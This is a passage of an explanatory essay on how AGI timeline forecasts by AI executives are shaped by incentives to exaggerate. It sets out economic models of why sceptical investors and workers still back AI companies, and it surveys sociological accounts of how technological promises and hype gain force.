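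He gains 2.4 units from those 0.6 years but still loses 4 by exaggerating. He would be better off if everyone were candid and believed, unless more than half the audience were credulous. Yet he keeps exaggerating, because the sceptical majority would still misread an honest date. The believers reduce his net loss, but he would exaggerate even without them.

Kartik and colleagues also allow for listeners who suspect the speaker but correct for his exaggeration by the wrong amount. If 60 per cent of the audience added only one year instead of two, and the rest corrected fully, the average belief would again be 0.6 years too early. An audience in which hardly anyone takes the executive at his word can therefore be as wrong, on average, as one in which a large minority believes him completely. This matters for AGI timelines because people can easily become suspicious of a forecast and still find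 it hard to know how much to correct it.

In another version of the model, the speaker faces no penalty for exaggerating and wants the audience's average belief to be wrong by a particular amount. He then exaggerates by that amount divided by the credulous share of the audience. If he wants an average error of 0.6 years, he exaggerates by two years when 30 per cent are credulous and by six years when only 10 per cent are. He gets the average error he wants in both cases, and all of it comes from the credulous listeners.

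The two versions differ on whether warning the public helps. Suppose a campaign against AI hype cuts the credulous share from 30 to 10 per cent. If exaggeration carries a penalty, the executive still exaggerates by two years, and the average error falls from 0.6 years to 0.2. If there is no penalty, he exaggerates three times as much, so the average error stays the same and the people the warnings failed to reach are misled more than before. Which version applies to AI companies depends on the penalty they face for exaggerating, which may be very small for distant dates.

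### When listeners don't know the motive

The models so far assume that listeners know exactly how much the speaker gains. Everyone knows that Huang sells chips, but outsiders can only guess how many more he expects to sell by announcing AGI. Paul Fischer and Robert Verrecchia modelled this kind of uncertainty for company reports in 2000, and Nguyen (2015) sets out their equations in *Reporting Bias*. In their model, listeners who cannot see an individual speaker's motive correct for the average motive.

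Suppose everyone privately expects AGI in ten years. Three speakers in four gain 2 units for each year sooner that people expect it, and one in four gains 10. With the same penalty for exaggerating as before, the mild majority exaggerate by one year and the bold minority by five. The average exaggeration is two years, so listeners add two years to every forecast. When a mild speaker says nine years, they conclude eleven. When a bold speaker says five, they conclude seven. When a speaker who refuses to exaggerate says ten, they conclude twelve. The bold speaker gains 30 units because listeners expect AGI three years sooner than he does, and loses 25 to the penalty, so he comes out ahead even though every listener adjusts for exaggeration.

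In the full model, listeners do more than add two years to a forecast. They also give every report less weight, because an early date may reflect a strong motive instead of good news. This reduces the reward for exaggerating, so the average exaggeration shrinks as doubt about motives grows, but honest reports also become less persuasive. *How Much Does The Market Know* (2019) explains that when investors know more about a manager's incentives, they react more strongly to his reports, which gives him more reason to bias them. If AI executives had to reveal exactly what they stood to gain from a forecast, listeners could correct it more accurately, but the executives might also exaggerate more.

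Audience suspicion hurts an honest speaker mainly when he has good news. In *An Analysis of Stock Recommendations*, Morgan and Stocken (2003) found that an honest analyst can sometimes convey bad news credibly but never good news, because a biased analyst would say the same thing. By this logic, an AI executive who knows that AGI is two years away cannot prove it by saying so.

### When a self-interested claim is credible

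Listeners have reason to believe a self-interested claim if making it would cost more for someone who knew it was false. A company can provide such a reason by signing contracts it can honour only if its systems improve on schedule, and an executive can do so by accepting pay that becomes worthless if the date slips. A lavish launch event provides no such reason because it costs the same whether AGI is near or far. Even the contracts and pay show only that the executive believes the claim, since someone sincere but mistaken would accept the same terms.

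In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Kartik (2008) notes that speakers who lie can face penalties after an audit, the work of faking evidence, or discomfort. Penalties require someone to discover the lie, so it matters a great deal how soon and how easily others can check a claim. In *Credibility of Management Forecasts*, Rogers and Stocken (2002) tested this on company earnings forecasts, which investors can compare with audited results. Where misstatements were hard to detect, managers of financially distressed firms were more optimistic than managers of healthy ones. Investors immediately discounted good-news forecasts by about the right amount, since later share returns showed no further correction for the bias. Stein's assumption that investors see through exaggeration holds up well for forecasts like these.

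Investors were less careful with bad news, initially taking it at face value even though it was also predictably biased. Managers in industries dominated by a few firms issued gloomier forecasts when misstatements were hard to detect, which fits an incentive to discourage new competitors. This is a reason not to believe every AI executive who plays down AGI. He may be giving up an advantage by doing so, but he may also want to deter a rival or calm a regulator.

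A penalty deters only people who expect to face it. *Financial Distress and the Credibility of Management Earnings Forecasts* (2003) applies this to managers of failing firms, who may lose their jobs before their forecasts can be checked. These managers had more reason to be optimistic, which gave investors more reason to doubt them. An AI founder is in a similar position if he can sell his shares before his predicted AGI date.

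Legal liability also discourages false claims. American law protects company forecasts made in good faith but not those that the speaker knew to be false, and Rogers and Stocken cite research finding that forecasts are unbiased when managers are raising money and the threat of a lawsuit is severe. Because nobody agrees on what AGI is, it is harder to prove that a speaker knew a forecast about it was false. An executive who refuses to define AGI therefore lowers his legal risk, but he also gives the audience less reason to believe his forecast.

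### Forecasts that nobody can check for years

In the timeline example, the executive bore the full penalty for exaggerating. Suppose instead that there is only a one in four chance that anyone will hold him to his date. His expected penalty falls to *a*²/4, and his best exaggeration rises from two years to eight. If he privately expects AGI in ten years, he will now say two. Investors who know his reasoning will add eight, but the 30 per cent who take him literally will expect AGI eight years too early, which makes the average belief 2.4 years too early. This version fits AGI timelines best, since forecasters have suffered so little for missing their dates.

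Exaggeration also has a limit, because nobody can forecast that AGI will arrive before today. Executives who want to subtract eight years from their real forecasts can only say that AGI is already here, whether they expect it in five years or next year. In Kartik's model, some speakers always make the boldest possible claim, and more do so as the penalty for lying shrinks. Listeners can no longer work out what each of these speakers privately believes. When Brockman and Huang both announced in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, people could not tell from their words alone whether a company had built it or expected to build it within a few years, so they had to look at what Astra could do.

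Long-range profit forecasts are a real case of claims that are hard to check. In *Managers' Forecasts of Long-Term Growth in Earnings*, Koo and Yeung collected predictions that American managers made from 2001 to 2009 about growth over the following three to five years. The managers forecast average growth of 15 per cent a year, but their firms achieved 3 per cent. Forecasts that were more optimistic than those of analysts contained no useful information about future growth. Share prices still rose on them, and the correction began only two years later, when the growth had failed to appear. The paper is a preliminary draft, so the exact figures may change. But the contrast with the short-range forecasts that Rogers and Stocken studied is what one would expect if investors learn how much to correct forecasts by seeing how earlier ones turned out.

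Investors in AGI have had little chance to learn how much to discount executives' forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists the lack of resolved predictions among the main weaknesses of AGI forecasting. An investor can know that an executive exaggerates without knowing whether to add two years or eight to the forecast. If she adds two when she should add eight, she will still expect AGI six years too early.

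Apart from Stein's, the models also assume that the speaker knows the truth or at least has better information than his audience, which may not be so here, since nobody knows when AGI will arrive. Srivastava, Mylovanov and Vohra (2024), in *Bayesian Bullshit*, study listeners who are unsure whether the speaker is informed at all, which is closer to the position of someone listening to an AGI forecast. Executives do see unreleased systems and experimental results, so they may well know more than outsiders about the coming year. That advantage shrinks as the forecast reaches further ahead, and so does the chance that anyone will hold them to it. Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90 per cent of code within months was therefore more useful to a listener than a date for AGI from him, even though he had much the same commercial interest in both.

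## Economic models of investing and working without full belief

Investors and engineers can allow for exaggeration in an executive's forecast, conclude that AGI probably won't arrive on time, and still put their money or careers into his company. A small chance of a huge payoff may justify the risk, and people sometimes have good reasons to follow a crowd they think is wrong. Economists have modelled several of these reasons, as well as the possibility that people who already own a stake avoid finding out whether it is a bad one.

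### A bet on a small chance

Suppose an investor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a company will build AGI in five years. If it does, her shares will be worth 30 times what she paid. If it doesn't, she will lose everything. She wants a return of 15 per cent a year for taking risks of this kind, so a dollar she receives in five years has a present value of about 50 cents. (The figures are invented.) The value to her today of each dollar she puts in is

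0.10 × 30 / 1.15⁵ ≈ 1.49

Suppose an investor sees a 10 per cent chance that AGI will arrive in five years and return 30 times her stake, and expects to lose everything otherwise. If she discounts future money at 15 per cent a year, each dollar she invests is worth about $1.49 today, so she should buy even though she will probably lose her money. If AGI is 20 years away instead, each dollar is worth only about 18 cents. To break even, she needs a probability of about 7 per cent for the five-year bet and 55 per cent for the 20-year bet. Someone who is 90 per cent sceptical can therefore accept the five-year bet, but the 20-year bet makes sense only for someone who thinks AGI more likely than not.

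The value of the bet rises by 15 per cent for each year sooner that the investor expects AGI. If an executive persuades her to expect it two years sooner, the shares become worth 32 per cent more to her. To get the same increase by persuading her that AGI is more likely to arrive at all, he would have to raise her probability from 10 per cent to more than 13 per cent.

The payoff of 30 times the stake is also an assumption, and the break-even probability depends heavily on it. Payoff estimates often come from the same people who predict when AGI will arrive. Masayoshi Son, for example, forecast AGI and a golden age in the same speech.

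| Payoff if AGI arrives | Break-even probability if AGI is 5 years away | Break-even probability if AGI is 20 years away |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times the stake | 20% | None: the bet loses even if AGI is certain |
| 30 times the stake | 7% | 55% |
| 100 times the stake | 2% | 16% |

An investor can thus be very sceptical about the date and still act on the sales pitch, because she has accepted the payoff without much thought. She has ordinary reasons to expect a smaller one. Rivals with similar systems could push prices down, governments could tax the gains, or the company could issue new shares to pay for its data centres. If it doubled the number of shares, each would have a claim on half as much, and the break-even probability for the five-year bet would rise from 7 to 13 per cent.

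The example undervalues the shares, because a company that never builds AGI may still sell useful software. If the shares would have a present value of 91 cents per dollar invested without AGI, even the 20-year bet breaks even. That investor is mostly buying a software business, with AGI as a small extra.

The same arithmetic applies to jobs. Suppose an AI company offers an engineer $50,000 less in yearly salary than another employer, but adds shares with a face value of $100,000. With the same 10 per cent chance and 30-fold payoff, those shares are worth $149,000 to him if AGI is five years away and $18,000 if it is 20 years away. He should take the job if he expects AGI within about 13 years. If the two salaries were equal, he would give up nothing by joining, whatever he thought about AGI. However, he can work for only one or two companies at a time, so he can't spread his risk as widely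 as an investor can.

### Riding a bubble

So far the investor has held her shares until AGI arrives or fails to. Most shareholders can sell much sooner, so the price that other people will pay matters more to them than the technology. Keynes wrote in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936) that it makes no sense to pay 25 for an investment you think is worth 30 if you also expect the market to value it at 20 in three months. By the same logic, it can make sense to pay 25 for a share you think is worth 10 if you expect to sell it for 30.

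Keynes compared professional investing to a newspaper competition in which readers picked the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize went to the reader whose picks came closest to the average choice. A sensible entrant ignored her own taste and picked the faces she thought others would pick, knowing they were doing the same. An investor in AI shares who reasons this way asks what other investors expect other investors to believe about AGI. A post such as Jensen Huang's "AGI has arrived" could then raise a share price even if everyone who read it doubted it, as long as each of them thought others would take it seriously.

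This explanation seems to need investors who don't know about each other's doubts, but the doubts about AGI are very public. Standard theory suggests that a bubble can't survive in those conditions. If everyone knew the price would fall on 1 December, they would try to sell on 30 November. The price would fall that day instead, so they would try to sell on 29 November, and so on back to the present. *Bubbles and Crashes* (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2003) shows how this reasoning can fail even when every professional investor knows the price is too high and together they have enough money to bring it down.

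In an invented example of their argument, ten large funds own shares in an AI company, and the price has risen above any sensible estimate of its value. One fund realises this in the first month, another in the second, and so on until the tenth. The price will collapse once three funds have sold. Each fund keeps its shares for eight months after realising they are overpriced, because the price is still rising.

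The first fund sells in month 9, the second in month 10 and the third in month 11, when the price collapses. By month 10 all ten funds know the shares are overpriced, but the price is still rising. The three that sold make a large profit, and the other seven lose their gains.

A fund takes this risk because it doesn't know how many others noticed the overpricing before it did. When it first notices, the crash could be one to ten months away. If eight months pass without a crash, the fund can work out that it was among the first three to notice and that the crash is at most two months away. By then it has profited from waiting and has also learned when to sell.

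In Abreu and Brunnermeier's model, an investor should sell her shares once the chance of a crash exceeds the extra growth from holding them, divided by the fraction of their price she would lose in a crash. Suppose the shares gain 2 per cent a month more than a safe investment, and a crash would wipe out 40 per cent of their price. She should hold them while the chance of a crash in the coming month is below 2/40, or 5 per cent. If the bubble grows until a crash would wipe out 80 per cent, she should sell once the chance passes 2.5 per cent.

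A fund manager may have to take more risk than that, because clients complain when she misses a rising market. If their complaints hurt her as much as losing another 1 per cent a month, she will accept a crash risk of up to 7.5 per cent. Hedge fund managers gave similar reasons for holding internet shares during the dot-com boom.

In this model, bubbles last longer when investors differ more about when the overpricing began. AI shares may be especially prone to this, because forecasts of AGI vary so widely that two investors who both expect a crash can disagree about the year. News matters mainly as a signal to sell together. An unexpected event that contains no information about the company can still bring the price down, because each investor expects the others to react to it. If too few investors sell, the bubble survives, and those who sold buy their shares back.

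Calling AGI talk marketing does little to share prices, perhaps partly because the accusation follows almost every announcement and so gives investors no reason to expect others to sell on that particular day. An unexpectedly disappointing product would be a better signal that others will sell.

The model also has limits as an account of AI investment. The funds profit from less sophisticated buyers who think the high growth will last forever, so somebody still has to believe the story. Keynes, by contrast, thought professionals could play the game among themselves, as people enjoy musical chairs knowing that some of them will end up without a seat. The model also requires that investors can sell quickly. Someone who buys into a private company and can't sell for years isn't riding a bubble in this sense, unless she is counting on selling to a later investor or after a stock-market listing.

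Timing the exit is hard even for clever people. Isaac Newton sold his South Sea shares in 1720 at a profit of £3,500, bought in again, and lost £20,000.

### Copying others to protect a reputation

Most large investors manage other people's money, and their careers depend on how competent they look. Keynes thought this discouraged independent judgement, because it is "better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally". Scharfstein and Stein (1990) modelled this idea in *Herd Behavior and Investment*. A year earlier, Stein had explained why managers inflate profits even though it fools no one.

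As an invented example, suppose that half of all fund managers are able and half are not, and nobody, including the managers, knows which are which. Able managers all see the same evidence about an AI company, and it is right 80 per cent of the time. Each of the others sees random evidence, which is right half the time. One manager buys the shares. A second manager's research then suggests he shouldn't. The two findings cancel out, so he thinks the investment is equally likely to succeed or fail.

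His employers will later see what both managers did and how the investment turned out. If they assume he followed his own research, they will estimate the chance that he is able as follows.

| | Investment succeeds | Investment fails |
|---|---|---|
| He bought too | 65% | 46% |
| He stayed out | 13% | 53% |

Employers' estimate of him averages about 56 per cent if he buys and 33 per cent if he stays out, so he buys whatever his research showed. Being wrong with others hurts him much less than being wrong alone, because even able managers sometimes all see the same misleading evidence. Employers who understand his incentives will learn nothing from his purchase and leave their estimate at 50 per cent, which is still better for him than 33.

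Scharfstein and Stein thought this kind of herding required able managers to make the same mistakes, but Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed in a comment on their paper that it usually doesn't. If able managers in the example saw independent evidence, the second manager would be indifferent between buying and staying out. But if everyone had initially thought success 55 per cent likely, he would copy the first manager, because success would still look more likely than failure after the two findings cancelled out. He would copy him even if his clients stood to lose twice as much from a failure as they would gain from a success. AGI timelines may create enough initial optimism for this kind of herding.

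### Copying others for what they know

People also copy each other when they have no employer to impress. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes people who face the same choice in turn. Each has some private information and can see what earlier people chose, but not why.

Suppose companies decide in turn whether to buy an expensive AI system that is equally likely to be worth the price or worthless. Each company runs a trial that gives the right answer 70 per cent of the time.

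1. The first company's trial goes well, and it buys.
2. The second company's trial goes badly. It can infer that the first trial went well, so the evidence is balanced. It tosses a coin and buys.
3. The third company's trial goes badly too. It sees two purchases and can't tell that the second came from a coin toss. It puts the chance that the system is worthwhile at 57 per cent, and buys.
4. The fourth company knows that the third would have bought whatever its trial showed, so it learns nothing from that purchase. It is in the same position as the third and also buys, as does every company after it.

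Two of the first three trials went badly. If the companies had shared their results, they would have put the chance that the system was worthwhile at 30 per cent and stopped buying. Instead they started an informational cascade, in which each new buyer sensibly ignores its own evidence. With trials this accurate, the companies settle on the wrong choice about one time in four, however many of them there are. If a hundred companies pooled their results, they would almost certainly choose correctly.

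A cascade rests on very little evidence, so it breaks easily. If someone published one more unfavourable trial after the third purchase, the next company whose own trial went badly would refuse to buy. Bubbles in Abreu and Brunnermeier's model are harder to break, because everyone already knows the price is too high.

Cascades probably explain purchases of AI tools and choices of career better than they explain share prices. The companies in the example all pay the same price, but a share becomes more expensive as people buy it, which gives later buyers a reason to stop and check. In laboratory tests, people also trust their own information more than the model assumes, which makes cascades rarer and shorter. And watching others is often a good way to learn. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2024), a review of thirty years of research, lists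 efficient pooling of information as a possible result, along with inaccurate decisions and a complete halt to learning.

Spending by AI companies can mislead people in a related way. An outsider may reason that executives wouldn't commit such sums to data centres unless they knew that AGI was close. Angeletos, Lorenzoni and Pavan (2007), in *Wall Street and Silicon Valley*, modelled this inference for periods of rapid technological change. Investors treat heavy spending as good news about future profits, so share prices rise. But companies base their spending partly on the share prices they expect. The spending is therefore weaker evidence of future profits than it seems, since some of it is a response to investors' own enthusiasm.

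### Fear of falling behind

A person may also buy AI shares because other people have them, without learning anything from their choices. In *Technological innovation and real investment booms and busts* (2007), DeMarzo, Kaniel and Kremer studied investors who compete for scarce goods. They found that cautious, rational people may invest so much in a risky new technology that they should expect to lose money on it.

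In a hypothetical town, every household has savings of $100,000, and all but one put $10,000 into AI shares. The shares have a 10 per cent chance of rising to nine times their price and otherwise become worthless, so on average they lose 10 per cent. The households that invested will each have $180,000 if the shares rise and $90,000 if they fail. Local house prices rise and fall with these households' savings.

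The household that stayed out always has $100,000. Nine times out of ten it can afford 11 per cent more house than its neighbours, and the tenth time 44 per cent less. If it fears being priced out of the town more than it values a slightly bigger house, it should buy the shares too. The shares would insure it against its neighbours' success, and people normally expect to lose a little on insurance.

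AGI gives people an unusually strong reason to hedge. A programmer who thinks it might replace her could buy AI shares to make up for lost wages, even if she thinks the forecasts are unlikely to come true. The more they frighten her, the more she would want the shares. Executives may reason similarly about their rivals. If a company overspends on AI along with its competitors, it wastes money, but if it is the only one to stay out and the technology works, it may not survive.

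### Reasons not to look at bad news

In all these models, people look at the evidence calmly, even if they then act against it. *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) models people who have a reason to avoid the evidence. They enjoy thinking about a good future and dread a bad one, so bad news hurts them before anything bad has happened. When they get bad news, they can accept it and change their plans, or explain it away and keep their hopes, at the risk of making worse decisions. Their optimism is a motivated belief, meaning one they hold partly because it is pleasant or profitable.

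People tend to avoid or discount bad news about money. Bénabou cites research showing that investors check their portfolios online far more often on days the market is up. Mutual-fund managers trade more boldly after a good year but don't become more cautious after a bad one.

He mainly asked when such denial spreads from one person to another. Suppose an employee has $1 million in her company's shares and learns that its next AI model is much weaker than the company had hoped. If her colleagues accept the news and cut spending, her shares will fall to $600,000. If they ignore it and keep building, her shares will fall to $100,000. Ignoring the news herself would spare her distress worth a tenth of the loss on her shares, but it would cost her $60,000 through bad decisions, such as turning down a better job.

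If her colleagues are realistic, looking away spares her $40,000 of distress but costs her $60,000, so she faces the facts. If they are in denial, their mistakes make the truth more painful, so looking away spares her $90,000 of distress and she joins them. The company can therefore settle into either realism or denial with the same staff and the same news.

Looking away doesn't spread when other people's optimism is useful. In a small start-up, colleagues who ignore discouraging news and keep working may preserve some of the shares' value. If their efforts limit her loss to $200,000, looking away saves her only $20,000 of distress, so she has less reason to do it than before. Bénabou uses this difference to separate healthy morale from harmful groupthink. He suggests that the same optimism can help a young company and endanger it later, once its bets are large enough to ruin everyone involved.

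The model implies that denial at AI companies should be more common among people who hold a large stake and can't easily leave. It should also pass mainly from leaders to staff, because an engineer can lose his job and savings through a chief executive's mistakes, while one engineer's mistakes hardly affect the chief executive. Staff may then share a leader's faith in a date for AGI without anyone pressing them to. They would also resent a colleague who brought up bad news, even though the company would have done better to protect such people from the start.

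Financial markets can behave like the employee's company. If an investor already holds a lot of an asset that is hard to sell, she loses more when others keep investing after a bad signal, which gives her more reason to ignore the signal too. Bénabou finds that a mania of this kind needs a plausible story about a lasting change, an asset whose value will stay uncertain for a long time, and investors who already have large holdings. All three are present in parts of the AI industry. Regulators and politicians can come to share this optimism if the boom has gone so far that admitting the problem would ruin their reputations.

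Warning people in this state that executives have a motive to exaggerate would do little, because they don't lack information. Employees of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, held on average 58 per cent of their pension savings in its shares. Most never moved the money, though they could have done so at almost any time.

### Telling the explanations apart

Someone who buys AI shares while doubting the timelines could fit any of these models. The models differ in their predictions of what she would do if her circumstances changed.

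| Explanation | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Bet on a small chance | She would buy even if she couldn't sell for ten years, and she loses interest when she moves her own date for AGI later |
| Riding a bubble | She calls the shares overpriced in private, and would refuse them if she couldn't sell for ten years |
| Protecting a reputation | She buys for her clients but not with her own savings |
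| Informational cascade | She changes her mind after one modest piece of public evidence, or once she learns why others bought |
| Fear of falling behind | She buys more when her peers do, even if she learns nothing from them, and accepts a poor expected return |
| Motivated belief | She invests her own savings, avoids bad news, and becomes more optimistic as her stake grows |

The ten-year test is the most useful of these because it separates people who want the technology's returns from people who want to sell to someone else. How people use their own money is also informative. Bénabou cites a study of the American housing boom in which managers who packaged mortgages for sale were more likely than outsiders to buy a house at the peak, and slower to sell as prices fell. Managers who knew they were selling bad mortgages would have done the opposite.

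None of these tests shows that the investors are wrong about AI. In the cascade example, companies that ignore their own trials still make the right choice three times out of four. Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel (2023), in *Herding Through Booms and Busts*, added herding to a model of the whole economy and found that a boom ends in a bust when the new technology is unproductive and investors' early information was too optimistic. If the technology is good, the same herding directs money to a worthwhile investment. Abreu and Brunnermeier assume that prices are too high and don't test it.

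Motivated belief is especially hard to detect while things are going well. In Bénabou's model, realists and people prone to denial behave identically until bad news arrives. AI investors got bad news when GPT-5 disappointed many users. Those who stayed optimistic may have been in denial, or they may have judged correctly that progress would soon pick up again.

A technology can also succeed while shares in the companies developing it lose value. Abreu and Brunnermeier point out that bubbles have often formed around inventions that raised productivity, including railways, electricity and the internet. In the internet boom and many earlier ones, experienced investors gradually realised that the full effects would take a long time and that only a few of the companies would survive. An investor could be right about when AGI will arrive and still lose money by backing a company that doesn't last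 until then.

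## Sociological accounts of how promises about technology gain force

Sociologists who study new technologies argue that when people start to plan around a claim about the future, their planning changes how the technology develops. The economic examples, by contrast, assumed that AGI was five or twenty years away regardless of what investors decided.

Borup, Brown and colleagues gave an overview of this field in a 2006 journal editorial, *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*. According to *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), a study of essays about AGI, they argue that promising a technology attracts investment, talent and legitimacy, which make the promise more likely to come true.

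### Forecasts that depend on who believes them

Suppose AGI needs 125 times as much computing power as today's largest training runs use. If funders think AGI is close and pay for fivefold growth every year, companies will reach it in three years. If funders are doubtful and pay only for a doubling every year, it will take about seven. The 125-fold requirement and the yearly doubling are invented, but fivefold is the recent annual growth rate for training runs, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

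Whether a forecast puts AGI three or seven years away, it will be right if funders believe it. An expectation that changes its own chances of coming true in this way is performative. Most listeners can ignore this effect because their opinions don't affect funding, but an investor as large as Masayoshi Son can't, because the date depends partly on his decisions.

Nerlich (2017) concludes in *Promises, promises, promises* that a promise in everyday speech creates an obligation, while sociologists use the word more loosely to mean something closer to potential, as in "a promising student". The difference has caused arguments, including one about geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the climate. The sociologist Jack Stilgoe said that the scientist David Keith had promised it would be cheap and technically easy. The journalist Oliver Morton objected that a promise carries a moral duty, and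 Keith couldn't see what promise he was making. Altman's statement that OpenAI knew how to build AGI was a promise only in the sociologists' sense. It could attract money and staff much as a commitment would, but nobody could accuse him of breaking his word if AGI came late.

### From promise to requirement

Van Lente (1993), in *Promising technology*, followed expectations through a research project at the chemical company AKZO, the rise of membrane technology, and the international race to build high-definition television. His central claim is that people convert promises into requirements. Someone says a technology could do something valuable, and others accept that it might. The technology then starts to look like a necessity, as Joly and Le Renard (2021) also observe, and people set goals and budgets for it. Researchers now have to deliver what was at first only a possibility.

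Borup and Konrad (2004), in *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy*, describe a cycle through which promises about technology gain force. A vague picture of a possible world leads people to specify what the technology must do. That specification justifies a "protected space", meaning funding and a project that let researchers work on the idea before it pays off. Their results support new promises, and the cycle starts again. The gap between what is promised and what the technology can do may shrink with each round, but Borup and Konrad warn that it doesn't always.

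Doubters get drawn in because they can meet a requirement without believing the promise behind it. For example, an engineer at a car company might think AGI is decades away, while her directors have heard otherwise and require an AI plan with every budget request. She writes one because she needs the budget, not because she is copying others or protecting her reputation, as the fund managers in the herding models were. Her plan then becomes part of the AI spending that the company reports to its shareholders.

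The largest technology companies may be in a similar position. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* treats their spending on AI as an implicit forecast, but warns that they may instead be spending because they fear a rival will reach AGI first or because they have few other attractive uses for so much capital.

### One round of the cycle for AGI

According to Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, OpenAI brought the promise of AGI into the mainstream in 2018, when it published its mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The mission set no date. In January 2023 Microsoft announced a $10 billion partnership with OpenAI, partly to fund work on AGI, and in April 2025 SoftBank led a funding round of up to $40 billion. By then the vague promise had become a specific profit target in the leaked agreement with Microsoft.

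Much of the money paid for computing power. Investors had some reason to expect results, because OpenAI researchers had reported in 2020 that larger models performed better, and ChatGPT's success seemed to confirm this. The models did improve. In September 2026, Huang greeted GPT-6 Astra by announcing both AGI and more Nvidia processors, declaring one promise kept while advertising the next round of spending.

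These events fit van Lente's account, but some also have a simpler explanation. The Microsoft deal came less than two months after ChatGPT launched, so Microsoft may mainly have wanted a share in a popular product. The support OpenAI received from Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and others in its first years is better evidence that the promise attracted money, because the company then had almost nothing to sell.

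The cycle can also run in reverse. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a leading training run already costs about $500 million in computing alone, and the next generation may cost $1 billion to $10 billion. If revenue doesn't follow, companies may cut spending sharply, and progress would then depend more on better algorithms. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) describes the same loop and adds that firms may push automation further to justify what they have already spent. Meanwhile, debts and share prices come to depend on returns arriving on time. A forecast that speeds up the technology can therefore also expose its funders to large losses if it is a few years too early.

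### Fictional expectations

The sociologist Jens Beckert doubts that investors can calculate the outcome of a decision like this. In *Imagined Futures* (2016), he argued that when the future is too uncertain to calculate, people rely on "fictional expectations", pictures of the future that they act on as if they were going to come true. Some of these pictures do come true, but investors can't know which ones will when they have to spend the money.

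If Beckert is right, the bet on a small chance of AGI is less of a calculation than it looks. An investor who multiplies a 10 per cent chance of AGI by a 30-fold payoff has no earlier AGIs from which to estimate either number. She takes both from a story about what AGI will do, so her result can be no more reliable than the story. Beckert's argument is weaker for short-term claims, which she can compare with recent trends.

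According to *The consequences of our expectations* (Carrigan, 2019), Beckert attributes four effects to fictional expectations. The first is that they coordinate people. A data-centre builder needs chips and electricity, the chip maker needs customers, and the power company wants to know that demand will last for decades. If all three plan for the same future, each can invest without waiting for the others. None of them has to believe in AGI, as long as each expects the others to keep building.

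### The certainty trough

MacKenzie (1998) argues in *The Certainty Trough* that people who use or manage a technology have fewer doubts about it than the people who build and test it. Those who build and test it know how often it goes wrong, while users and managers see mostly finished results. Uncertainty is high again among outsiders who oppose the technology or favour a rival one. In MacKenzie's best-known example, the guidance of nuclear missiles, these outsiders included supporters of bomber aircraft. The trough is the dip where users and managers fall on a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work.

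*A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) examined hopes for transplanting animal organs into people, using interviews with researchers, surgeons and policy staff and focus groups with the public. Those hopes had faded by then, as had hopes for gene therapy, and the people closest to the laboratory were just as wary of the new excitement about stem cells. People further away were more likely to treat stem cells as a fresh case. The public may likewise not hold the failed forecasts of the 1960s against AGI timelines if it sees language models as a new technology with no record of failure. The study was small, though, and people are sometimes right to treat a new technology as a fresh case.

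Brown and Michael also found an exception among scientists who were cautious as researchers but made confident claims when raising money. A person who switches between these roles may not feel a contradiction. The heads of AI companies have both roles, since they see unreleased models and must also raise money for the next ones.

If MacKenzie's certainty trough applies to AGI, the people with the fewest doubts should be corporate customers, investors, politicians and reporters, who hear about every new model but seldom watch one fail. Andrej Karpathy fits this pattern, because he has built such systems and gave much longer timelines than most company heads. Armstrong's recount of old predictions is evidence against it, because the people working on AGI were the more optimistic ones. MacKenzie drew the trough as a rough sketch based on several studies, so it is a reason to ask how close a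 confident person is to the technology, but it can't replace measuring confidence.

### Ordinary hype and deep hype

The best-known model of hype is the consulting firm Gartner's "hype cycle", in which expectations of a new technology rise sharply, collapse into disillusionment, and then settle at a realistic level as people learn what it is good for. Belsunces Gonçalves cites researchers who call the model a folk theory and others who find it inaccurate and too simple to capture the many accidents that shape a technology.

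Expectations often don't follow the curve. Borup and Konrad note that they can collapse and recover several times in the same field, as happened with AI. Brown and Michael point out a circularity in any account that runs from early optimism to later disappointment. Analysts decide that a technology is young because hopes for it are high, then explain the high hopes by its youth. In the autumn of 2025, after GPT-5, an analyst could easily have placed AGI on the curve's descent into disillusionment. A few months later forecasters were moving their dates earlier again, which she could not have predicted from the curve.

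Belsunces Gonçalves thinks AGI is better described by a concept he calls deep hype. Ordinary hype forms around a product or a breakthrough and makes an opportunity seem about to disappear, whereas deep hype promises to transform civilisation at some undefined time, which keeps the opportunity open for years. He reached this view by reading blog posts, interviews, testimony and company documents from AGI's leading promoters and critics. He sorted the uncertainties in these sources into nine areas, four about the technology and five about its consequences.

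| Area | What stays open | Example from his material |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | What "general" means | Most papers on AGI don't define it |
| Application | What people would use AGI for | Demis Hassabis mentions curing diseases, finding new energy sources and colonising the galaxy |
| Timing | When it will arrive | In 2011 Shane Legg of DeepMind gave even odds by 2028; in 2024 Altman put superintelligence "a few thousand days" away |
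| Value | How it would make money | OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later allowed investors a capped profit |
| Governance | Who should control it | Altman warned the US Senate of its dangers; the investor Marc Andreessen opposes regulation |
| Economy | Whether it brings abundance or unemployment | Altman expects the price of many goods to "fall dramatically"; an OpenAI working paper describes major effects on jobs |
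| Geopolitics | Whether it will decide the rivalry between the US and China | Military analysts compare it to nuclear technology |
| Survival | Whether it will save or destroy humanity | The AI researcher Ben Goertzel foresees people uploading their minds; Geoffrey Hinton warns of disaster |
| Ethics | Whether people have a duty to build it or to hold back | Andreessen calls deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder" |

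People can refute a promise only by observing something that contradicts it. That was possible with Musk's dated forecast, but no event could contradict a promise that AI will one day surpass us all. A speaker whose date has slipped can also turn to other areas, arguing that the country must still beat China or that such a dangerous technology should be in responsible hands. Belsunces Gonçalves adds that broad promises survive disappointment better than narrow ones because their promoters can attach them to something new.

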